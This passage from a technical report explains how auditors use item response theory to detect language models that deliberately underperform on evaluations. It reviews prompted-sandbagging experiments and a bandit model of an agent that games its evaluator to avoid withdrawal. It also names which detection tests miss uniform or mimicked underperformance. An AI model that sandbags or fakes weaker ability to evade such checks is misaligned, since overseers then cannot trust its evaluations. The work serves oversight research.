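Scores on some safety benchmarks partly reflected reasoning ability. Scores on BBQ, a test of social stereotyping, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. A model that fails BBQ items may simply have lost track of who did what in the story. HarmBench scores as a whole correlated with safety, but scores on its questions about copyrighted text, such as requests for song lyrics, were more closely related to reasoning. On WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, Ai2 counted a refusal or wrong answer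 as the desired result, so stronger reasoners scored lower. An auditor who used these item estimates to look for sandbagging would have to reverse the scoring first.

BenchMIRT predicted 79% of held-out responses correctly. A simpler rule, which assumed a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark, predicted 70%. But that rule ignores item difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show how much the second ability adds to ordinary item response theory. All the models were from March 2025 or earlier, and Ai2 notes that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different abilities.

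Luo and colleagues use a more flexible method, the latent space item response model. It places every model and every item on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them:

logit P = θ − b − distance

A model does better on items near it on the map than its ability θ and the items' difficulty b alone would predict, and worse on items far away. The auditor reads the items that lie together to find out why they do, so the axes don't need to represent named abilities. In a BBH task about following directions, the 145 items whose answer was "No" formed one group and the 105 whose answer was "Yes" formed a separate one, so the map reflected answering habits.

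In the test on held-back responses described earlier, adding the map raised the typical probability of an observed response from 70.2% to 71.7%. The researchers warn that the map's broad patterns are more stable than its details.

### When an extra ability hides the failure

This flexibility can hide the failures the audit is meant to detect. In the dangerous-chemistry example, the AI's log-odds of success on 20 items fell by 2 (γ = −2). A two-ability model reproduces this drop exactly if the 20 items have a discrimination of 1 on the second ability, the other 80 have 0, and the AI's second ability is −2. The failures then match the model's predictions, so l_z returns to normal whether the AI lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

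One unusual model among 134 is unlikely to add a new ability to the fit. But if the models in the cohort already vary in their knowledge of chemistry, the fit can explain the suspect model's failures by giving it a low chemistry ability. The interaction map makes this easier because it can move the suspect model away from whatever items that model failed.

The auditor can avoid some of this by fitting the item parameters without the suspect model and its close relatives, then estimating the suspect model's chemistry ability from harmless chemistry items only. This is much like the regression with a separate marker for all chemistry items. The check fails if the suspect model also underperforms on the harmless items, so the auditor should report a low chemistry estimate as a finding instead of correcting for it.

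### Memorised items

A model trained on test items and their answers may pass hard items it could not otherwise solve. Suppose a model with a true ability of 0 has memorised 10 of the 20 hardest items in the five-band benchmark. Its expected score rises from 50 to about 59, which raises its estimated ability to about 0.5. Its l_z then averages about −3.3, a stronger signal than the shallow model's. About two-thirds of the signal comes from the unexpected passes. Most of the rest comes from easier items, where the model's ordinary failures look too frequent because memorisation has inflated its estimated ability.

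An auditor who saw only the low l_z, or only the list of failed easy items, might conclude that a capable model was hiding what it could do. The first sign of memorisation is that the person response function shows the success rate jumping in the hardest band. The auditor can test for memorisation directly by rewriting the hard items with different names and numbers. If the model had memorised the answers, its success rate should drop far more on the new versions than that of other models.

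Wrong answer keys provide another check. A model can work out a correct answer, but it is unlikely to independently reach the same wrong answer as the key. Land and Bikel studied reward models, which developers use during training to score other models' responses. On items with apparently wrong labels, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers.

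This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model was trained on the test. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public sources, which could include the test items by accident. They could also have selected versions that scored well on public benchmarks. Or the model might follow the same rule as the people who wrote the labels, such as preferring shorter answers.

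### Preferences for particular answers

A model that favours option A will pass some hard items where A is correct and fail some easy ones where it isn't. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy varied with the correct letter in different ways for two versions of Mistral 7B, which correctly answered 109 and 113 of 250 questions about humorous misspellings. One did about 30 percentage points better when the correct answer was A, and about 35 points worse when it was C. Which letter is correct has little to do with difficulty, so the misfit appears in every difficulty band.

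The auditor can add each item's correct answer to the regression as a feature. A better test is to shuffle the options and ask again. If the failures follow a letter or a position instead of the question, an answering habit is the likely cause. This pattern doesn't rule out sandbagging, since instructions to underperform can also produce a position preference.

The scoring method can strengthen the pattern. In an experiment with 18 models, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed only whether they compared the probabilities of the labels, such as "(B)", or of the options' full text. Items with the same correct label clustered more on the map when they scored the labels.

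When the labels were reassigned without moving the options, the models chose the same option in 57% of cases and the same label in only 19%, so attachment to a letter explained a minority of the choices. But because each option kept both its text and its position, the experiment could not distinguish a preference for the third position from a belief that the third option was right.

Statistical correction is less reliable than changing the format. Removing the estimated effect of the correct answer moved Phi from 396th to 814th among the 1,348 models and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. But the smaller experiment also ranked 17 models by full-text scores, without labels in the prompt, and the correction lowered the correlation between that ranking and the label-score ranking from 0.98 to 0.88.

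### Refusals and answers the software misreads

Many graders look for a phrase such as "Answer: B" and mark a response wrong if they can't find it. If the grader misses 8% of answers at random, the model in the five-band example is marked wrong on about 2.5 of the 20 easiest items instead of 0.9. In the hardest band, the expected failures rise only from 14.6 to 15.1. A model that deliberately threw away 8% of its correct answers would produce the same pattern.

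That rate is realistic. Sharma and colleagues could not read 8.2% of their responses. Some DeepSeek models returned nothing, Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety filter blocked some answers, and smaller models failed while running. The median model had 99.7% of its responses usable, but the worst model they could score had only 50.9%. If Sharma and colleagues had marked every missing answer wrong, a few models would have shown large misfit for technical reasons. They kept only the 29 models with at least 95% of their responses usable.

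For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, one author checked 420 automatically scored items and found 40 cases where the software had misread a response and only one with a wrong label. Truong and colleagues describe a grader that rejects "$4.00" when the answer key has "4". Reviewers can easily find such errors, but only if they read the responses as well as the questions and the key.

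Refusals need separate treatment because they cluster by topic. A cautious model may refuse many of the dangerous-chemistry items, which gives a negative γ even if it could answer them all correctly. The auditor should record each response as correct, incorrect or missing, and calculate the misfit twice, once with missing answers marked wrong and once with them left out. If the misfit disappears when they are left out, it came from the refusals. The auditor still needs to explain the refusals, because declining to answer is another way to avoid showing knowledge.

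### Unreliable judges

Open-ended answers need a judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-queried the same endpoints (the addresses through which providers serve models), a median of 2.8% of results changed under the classifier judge and 25% under the similarity judge. A fixed cutoff turns a similarity score into a pass or a fail, so a slight rewording can change the result.

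If random scoring errors caused all of the disagreement, runs that differed on 25% of items would each have about 15% of their scores wrong. The honest model in the five-band benchmark would then appear to fail about 3.6 of the 20 easiest items, and its l_z would average about −2.5. At 2.8% disagreement, it would appear to fail only 1.2 of them.

This misfit arises only if the auditor's item parameters come from cleaner scores. If the same judge scored the whole cohort, its errors lower the estimated discriminations, and failures on easy items look less surprising. It is therefore risky to use a new judge for the suspect alone. A judge can also be biased, for example by passing any medical answer that tells the reader to consult a professional. Repeating the scoring won't expose such a bias, because the judge makes the same mistake each time.

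Scoring the same saved responses twice shows how inconsistent the judge is. Collecting new responses and scoring them with the same judge also captures variation in the model's answers. A second judge, or a person reading a sample, can then reveal mistakes the first judge makes consistently.

### Shared ancestry

Developers often build new models from existing ones or train several models on the same data. If most models in the calibration cohort come from one family, a flaw they share, like the arithmetic flaw, goes unnoticed. A model from outside the family can also look abnormal merely because it differs from the rest.

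Related models also make a cohort seem larger than it is. Suppose the 36 Qwen models' results on each item in the safety study had a correlation of 0.3 after allowing for ability. The 36 models would then be worth only about three independent models for estimating that item's difficulty.

Some cohort members may be the same model under two names. In the safety study, two catalogue entries disagreed with each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of items. Each disagreed with itself slightly more often, on 10.0% to 10.2% of items, when the researchers asked again. The researchers think both names probably led to the same model.

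Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had results correlated at 0.8 or more. This removes near-copies, but they acknowledge that the remaining models are still related and amount to fewer than 114 independent ones. An auditor can go further by removing one model family at a time, re-estimating the item parameters and checking whether the suspect model still stands out.

Models related to the suspect model are useful for comparison once they are out of the cohort. If they fail the same easy items, the cause is probably their shared training rather than an accident of one test run. But that training could also have produced a tendency to underperform.

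### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks should come first, along with those that could make later results meaningless. A sensible order is:

1. Read the responses behind the most surprising failures, and separate refusals, empty outputs and misread answers from real errors. This needs no new data.
2. Score the saved responses again, then collect a fresh set, to find out how much of the misfit could come from the judge or the endpoint.
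3. Have people review the keys and wording of items that any of several strong models failed, without telling them which model is under suspicion.
4. Shuffle the answer options and repeat the multiple-choice items.
5. Write new versions of the hard items that the model unexpectedly passed.
6. Estimate the item parameters again without the suspect's relatives, and then without each of the other large families in turn.
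7. Fit a model with a second ability, using items chosen beforehand to measure it.

The auditor fits the second ability last because it can absorb errors from all the other causes, as well as any deliberate failure. If the auditor fitted it first, wrong answer keys in chemistry could look like a weakness in chemistry, and nobody would go back to read the questions.

Whenever a check changes the items or the scoring, the auditor should apply the change to every model in the cohort, re-estimate the abilities and find a new cutoff. The auditor should also record how much of the misfit each step removes. With seven checks available, an auditor who stops at the first one that brings l_z back above the cutoff could explain away almost any flag. If correcting two wrong keys only moves l_z from −2.8 to −2.6, most of the misfit still needs an explanation.

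## Experiments with models told to underperform

Checks like these can explain a flag, but they don't show how often l_z would catch a model that was changing its behaviour for the test. To measure that, researchers need models whose behaviour they already know, and the easiest way to get them is to tell a model in the prompt how to behave.

### The HarmBench audit

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with 196 items from HarmBench, where a refusal counts as the correct response. A system prompt told the model that this was an evaluation and that it should behave with maximum caution. The researchers wrote the prompt in three framings (a plain instruction, a persona and an incentive) and gave it three scopes:

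- In uniform runs, the instruction covered every item.
- In targeted runs, it covered only the category of harm in which the model was weakest.
- In triggered runs, it applied only when a trigger phrase appeared.

The auditor did not know in which runs the model had been told to underperform, and had no normal run of the suspect model for comparison. The test flagged a run if its l_z was −0.87 or lower, a cutoff that flags 10% of the ordinary cohort.

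| Runs flagged | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Triggered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Uniform | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The test caught nearly all the targeted and triggered runs, but 31 runs are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. If the runs were independent, the true rate for targeted runs could be anywhere from about 74% to 98%. The uncertainty is larger if the same few models appeared under all three framings.

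Among the uniform runs, l_z flagged four of the 21 that used the plain or persona framing. With a 10% false-alarm rate, 21 honest models would produce at least four flags about 15% of the time, so these runs are little evidence that l_z detected anything. It did much better under the incentive framing, perhaps because the models applied that instruction unevenly, but ten runs are too few to say.

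### Why a uniform change looks like a different ability

If the instruction raises the log-odds of refusing by the same amount on every item, the Rasch model cannot distinguish this from a rise in ability, just as it cannot isolate a feature that every item shares. The ability estimate rises to match, and l_z shows no misfit.

In the uniform runs, estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 logits. In the five-band benchmark, that increase would raise a model's ability from 1 to 2.69 and cut its expected failures from 33 to about 12. From the easiest band to the hardest, it would fail 0.2, 0.5, 1.3, 3.1 and 6.7 items on average, exactly as an honest model of that ability would. The match is less exact in the two-parameter model, where a constant change in log-odds corresponds to a larger change in ability on items with low discrimination.

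A model that took the instruction to the extreme and refused everything would have no failures. Its l_z would normally be positive, so a test that flags only large negative values would not flag it.

In the targeted and triggered runs, estimated ability rose by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits, so the extra refusals stood out against the estimate. Each extra refusal turned a failure into a pass, so the surprise came mainly from unexpected successes. The dangerous-chemistry example has the opposite pattern, with unexpected failures on part of the test.

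### Comparing a model with its own past

A uniform change is easy to see if the auditor already knows the model's usual ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' second test re-estimated the model's ability from 40 items and compared the result with its historical estimate. It flagged a run if the difference exceeded the smallest gap that 40 items could resolve at that ability level. The test caught 84% of the uniform runs, including every plain and persona run that l_z had missed.

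The two tests complement each other because of the size of the shifts. If 40 items all had a discrimination of 1 and an even chance of success, the ability estimate would have a standard error of about 0.32 logits. A shift of 0.3 logits could easily be due to chance, while a shift of 1.69 is more than five standard errors.

Together, the tests detected between 94% and 97% of runs in every scope, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the pair. If each test independently flagged 10% of honest models, the pair would flag 19%.

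The ability test also needs a reliable estimate of the model's past ability. A newly released model has none, and a model that has always behaved differently on tests would show no shift. A shift may also have a cause other than deliberate underperformance, such as a model update or a different system prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the same test to detect when a provider has substituted one model for another.

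### More caution is not hidden knowledge

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call all these runs sandbagging, but the prompts asked for more caution, and the models' measured ability to refuse went up. The experiment resembles a case where a model behaves more safely during an evaluation than in ordinary use. It didn't test whether l_z can detect a model that knows the answer to a chemistry question but gives a wrong one.

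The models were also following an explicit instruction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect models trained to vary their behaviour to be harder to catch, but they did not test any. A model trained to mimic a weaker model's whole response profile might show no misfit.

### Scoring below chance

Clinical neuropsychologists give patients who may be faking memory loss a series of forced-choice questions. A patient who remembers nothing will score near chance, so one who scores well below chance probably knows some of the answers and is avoiding them. In item response theory, chance corresponds to the guessing floor c. No ability level, however low, predicts a success rate below that floor, so low ability cannot explain such a score.

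*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested deliberate underperformance in three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini). The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and had ten options each, so chance accuracy was 10%. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects under four conditions, giving 24,000 responses in total. In the sandbagging condition, the prompt told the model to underperform as if it were much weaker.

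Cacioli registered the plan before collecting data. The idea would pass if at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance (about 29 or fewer correct answers out of 500). None did, and the lowest accuracy was 15.6%, for Llama in law.

Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction to underperform, and between 61% and 89% of their answers, depending on the subject, were the same as under honest instructions. Llama complied, and its accuracy in economics fell from 49.2% to 30.0%. It shifted towards the middle letters, choosing E for 31.8% of its answers and F for 26.1%, and did not seem to be avoiding the correct option. The instruction raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points on physics questions whose correct answer was E and lowered it by 22.7 points where the correct answer was A.

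Falling below chance also takes far more deliberate failure than it may seem. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers, guesses among ten options on the rest, and deliberately misses a share d of the answers it knows. Its accuracy is

k(1 − d) + 0.1(1 − k)

If a model knows a fraction k of the answers, deliberately misses a fraction d of those and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is below the chance level of 0.1 only if d is greater than 0.9, whatever the value of k. A model that deliberately missed 80% of the answers it knew would still be expected to score above chance. Llama's honest accuracy of 27.4% in physics corresponds to knowing about 19% of the answers. If it had deliberately missed all of those and guessed the rest, it would still have got about 40 of the 500 questions right, which is not significantly below the 50 expected by chance.

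A model with only a hunch about the answer can still pick an option that is very probably wrong. Cacioli saw this when another prompt asked for the option least likely to be correct. Qwen's accuracy fell to 3.0% in physics and 2.4% in economics, and Phi's ranged from 3.0% to 8.4% across the four subjects, while Llama's stayed above 10%. Qwen and Phi could therefore avoid correct answers, but they did not do so when told to underperform.

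A score well below chance would be strong evidence that the model was avoiding correct answers, if the auditor had first ruled out wrong answer keys, which can also put a strong model below chance. A score above chance is weak evidence either way.

### Changing the order of the options

MMLU-Pro lists its options in a fixed order, so E and F might simply have held the most tempting wrong answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by giving the same three models the same 2,000 questions with the options rotated by one to nine places, so that every option moved to a new letter. Only Llama changed its behaviour enough under the sandbagging prompt to qualify for the main test.

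After the answer options are rotated, Llama should pick the same letter if it chooses by letter, or the same option under its new letter if it chooses by content. The preregistered rule for confirming a choice by letter required Llama to repeat the letter on more than 50% of questions. Llama repeated the letter on 37.3%, followed the content on 19.7%, and did neither on the other 43.0%, so the result was ambiguous under that rule.

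The overall distribution of answer letters barely changed, though. Llama chose E for 51.2% of its answers before the options were rotated and 49.9% after. After the rotation, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Under honest instructions, the rotation had no detectable effect on accuracy.

These results are compatible. Llama strongly preferred certain letters, but the content of the options still influenced its choices. If it had ignored the question and drawn each letter at random from its overall distribution, it would have repeated its letter on about 31% of questions and followed the content on about 8%. Both observed rates are higher, particularly the second.

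A third study supports this. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, gave Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B six instructions to underperform and checked whether success still depended on difficulty. Each model answered each question once per condition, so a "difficult" question was simply one the model had missed under honest instructions. A negative correlation means that the model still tended to succeed on the questions it could normally answer. For Llama-3-8B, four of the instructions gave:

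| Instruction | Accuracy | Answers on the favourite letter | Correlation of difficulty with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 38.4% | 14.4% | |
| Vague request to do badly | 29.9% | 23.2% | −0.57 |
| Sandbag on the evaluation | 21.7% | 49.6% | −0.37 |
| Imitate lower capability | 14.2% | 53.3% | −0.18 |
| Find the likely answer, then avoid it | 9.9% | 99.9% | +0.07 |

Under the ordinary sandbagging instruction, the model chose the same letter for half its answers, but its success still depended on difficulty. An auditor who checked only for that dependence would have found it and might not have investigated further. Under the last instruction, the model was supposed to behave in the way the below-chance test is meant to detect, but it answered "I" almost every time and scored at chance.

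A letter preference can also cause enough misfit for l_z to flag the model. Suppose the five-band benchmark has ten options per item and a guessing floor of 0.1, and a model with an ability of 1 answers "E" on a random half of the items. Its success rate drops from 96% to 53% in the easiest band and from 34% to 22% in the hardest. Its l_z averages about −2.8, as low as the shallow model's.

These findings come from small models explicitly told to underperform. Cacioli points out that other high-pressure prompts might produce the same letter preference without any sandbagging, and that a more capable model could choose wrong answers by their content and so show no letter preference.

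### A test based on the order of scores

The tests so far ignore the order in which a model completes its tasks. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) uses that order to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between actions with random rewards. In this version, an agent completes 50 tasks, choosing one of five actions for each. Each response is scored from 0 (safe) to 90 (extremely dangerous), and the actions' average scores range from 2.4 to 78.4.

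The agent prefers high scores, but if its running total reaches a limit, the evaluator withdraws the agent, which then loses what it has gained. If the total stays under the limit, the agent can act as dangerously as it likes for a further period. Dyer and colleagues show that an agent with perfect foresight will often sandbag. With a limit of 1,000, it takes the most dangerous action for roughly the first five to ten tasks and then mixes in safer ones.

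The test compares this strategy with that of an incompetent agent, which takes the safest action every time. For an observed sequence of scores, the evaluator calculates

probability of the scores if the agent is incompetent / probability of the scores if it is sandbagging

A high ratio is evidence of incompetence rather than sandbagging. The null hypothesis here is that the agent is sandbagging, so the significance level limits the chance of clearing an agent that is. With l_z, the null hypothesis is that the model is honest, so the significance level limits the chance of flagging an honest model.

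Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences of each kind at several settings. With a limit of 500, the test separated the two almost perfectly, even when the agent expected an extremely long period of freedom. With a limit of 100 and only 100 tasks of freedom to follow, the test was almost useless. Under the strict limit, a sandbagging agent has to take the safest action nearly all the time, as the incompetent agent does. Even an agent that always took the safest action would have about a 55% chance of reaching that limit by bad luck.

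Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from learning how strict the evaluation is or how much freedom it would get afterward, to make any sandbagging easier to detect. They acknowledge that an agent that knows about the test could choose a different strategy.

Evaluators cannot apply the test to a language model in its current form, because they would need to know the range of scores that each action produces and the exact strategy a sandbagging agent would follow. The test's description of incompetence is also too simple, since a weak model still solves some easy tasks. Item response theory could provide a more realistic pattern of expected failures, but the simulations did not include item difficulty.

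### What a flag is worth

As the earlier example with 200 models showed, most flags can be false when underperformance is rare. Suppose now that an auditor tests 10,000 models, of which only 1% change their behaviour in a way that l_z can detect. With 90% detection and 10% false alarms:

1. Of the 100 underperforming models, the test flags 90.
2. Of the 9,900 honest models, it flags 990.
3. Of the 1,080 flagged models, 90 are true cases, or about 8%.

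Even for those 90, the flag doesn't establish that the behaviour is strategic. The result depends heavily on how common underperformance is, which nobody knows, and on the detection rate. The last column uses the 35% rate from the uniform runs:

| Share of models underperforming | True cases among flagged models, 90% detection | True cases among flagged models, 35% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
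| 1% | 8.3% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 50% | 28% |

Not being flagged is informative only if the test would probably have caught the behaviour. If the test detects 90% of underperforming models, an unflagged model's chance of underperforming falls from 1% to about 0.1%, but if it detects 35%, the chance falls only to 0.7%.

### Adding independent evidence

A follow-up test can change these figures a great deal. Suppose it detects 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of honest models. Applied to the 1,080 flagged models, it flags 72 of the 90 true cases and about 50 of the 990 honest ones. A flagged model's chance of being a true case therefore rises from 8% to about 59% if the second test also flags it, and drops to about 2% if the second test does not.

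This works only if the second test's errors differ from the first's. Many of the 990 honest models may have been flagged because they have unusual strengths and weaknesses, and a second person-fit test on similar items would flag many of them again. If it flagged 60% of them, failing both tests would raise the chance of a true case only from 8% to 11%. Recalculating the misfit from the same responses with another statistic adds even less.

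Stronger evidence would come from recovering the ability the model seemed to lack. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, after making them sandbag through prompts or several kinds of training. They found that the intention to sandbag lay along a single direction in the model's internal activations. Resetting that direction to its honest value at one suitable layer restored the models' full capability. If a flagged model started solving the items it had failed after this change, a lack of knowledge would no longer explain those failures. The method requires access to the model's internals, and Tan and colleagues demonstrated it on models they had deliberately made to sandbag.

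Asking the model whether it is sandbagging is much easier but less reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested several models with 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging, including five models that nobody had trained to sandbag. Of those five, Llama-3.3-70B wrongly answered "yes" to three questions and Llama-3.1-8B to six, while Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models wrongly answered "yes" to none. If an auditor treated any "yes" as a confession, two of the five ordinary models would be false alarms. At that rate, about 396 of the 990 honest models flagged by l_z would also answer "yes" at least once. Even if all 90 true cases did too, a flagged model that answered "yes" would have only about a 19% chance of being a true case.
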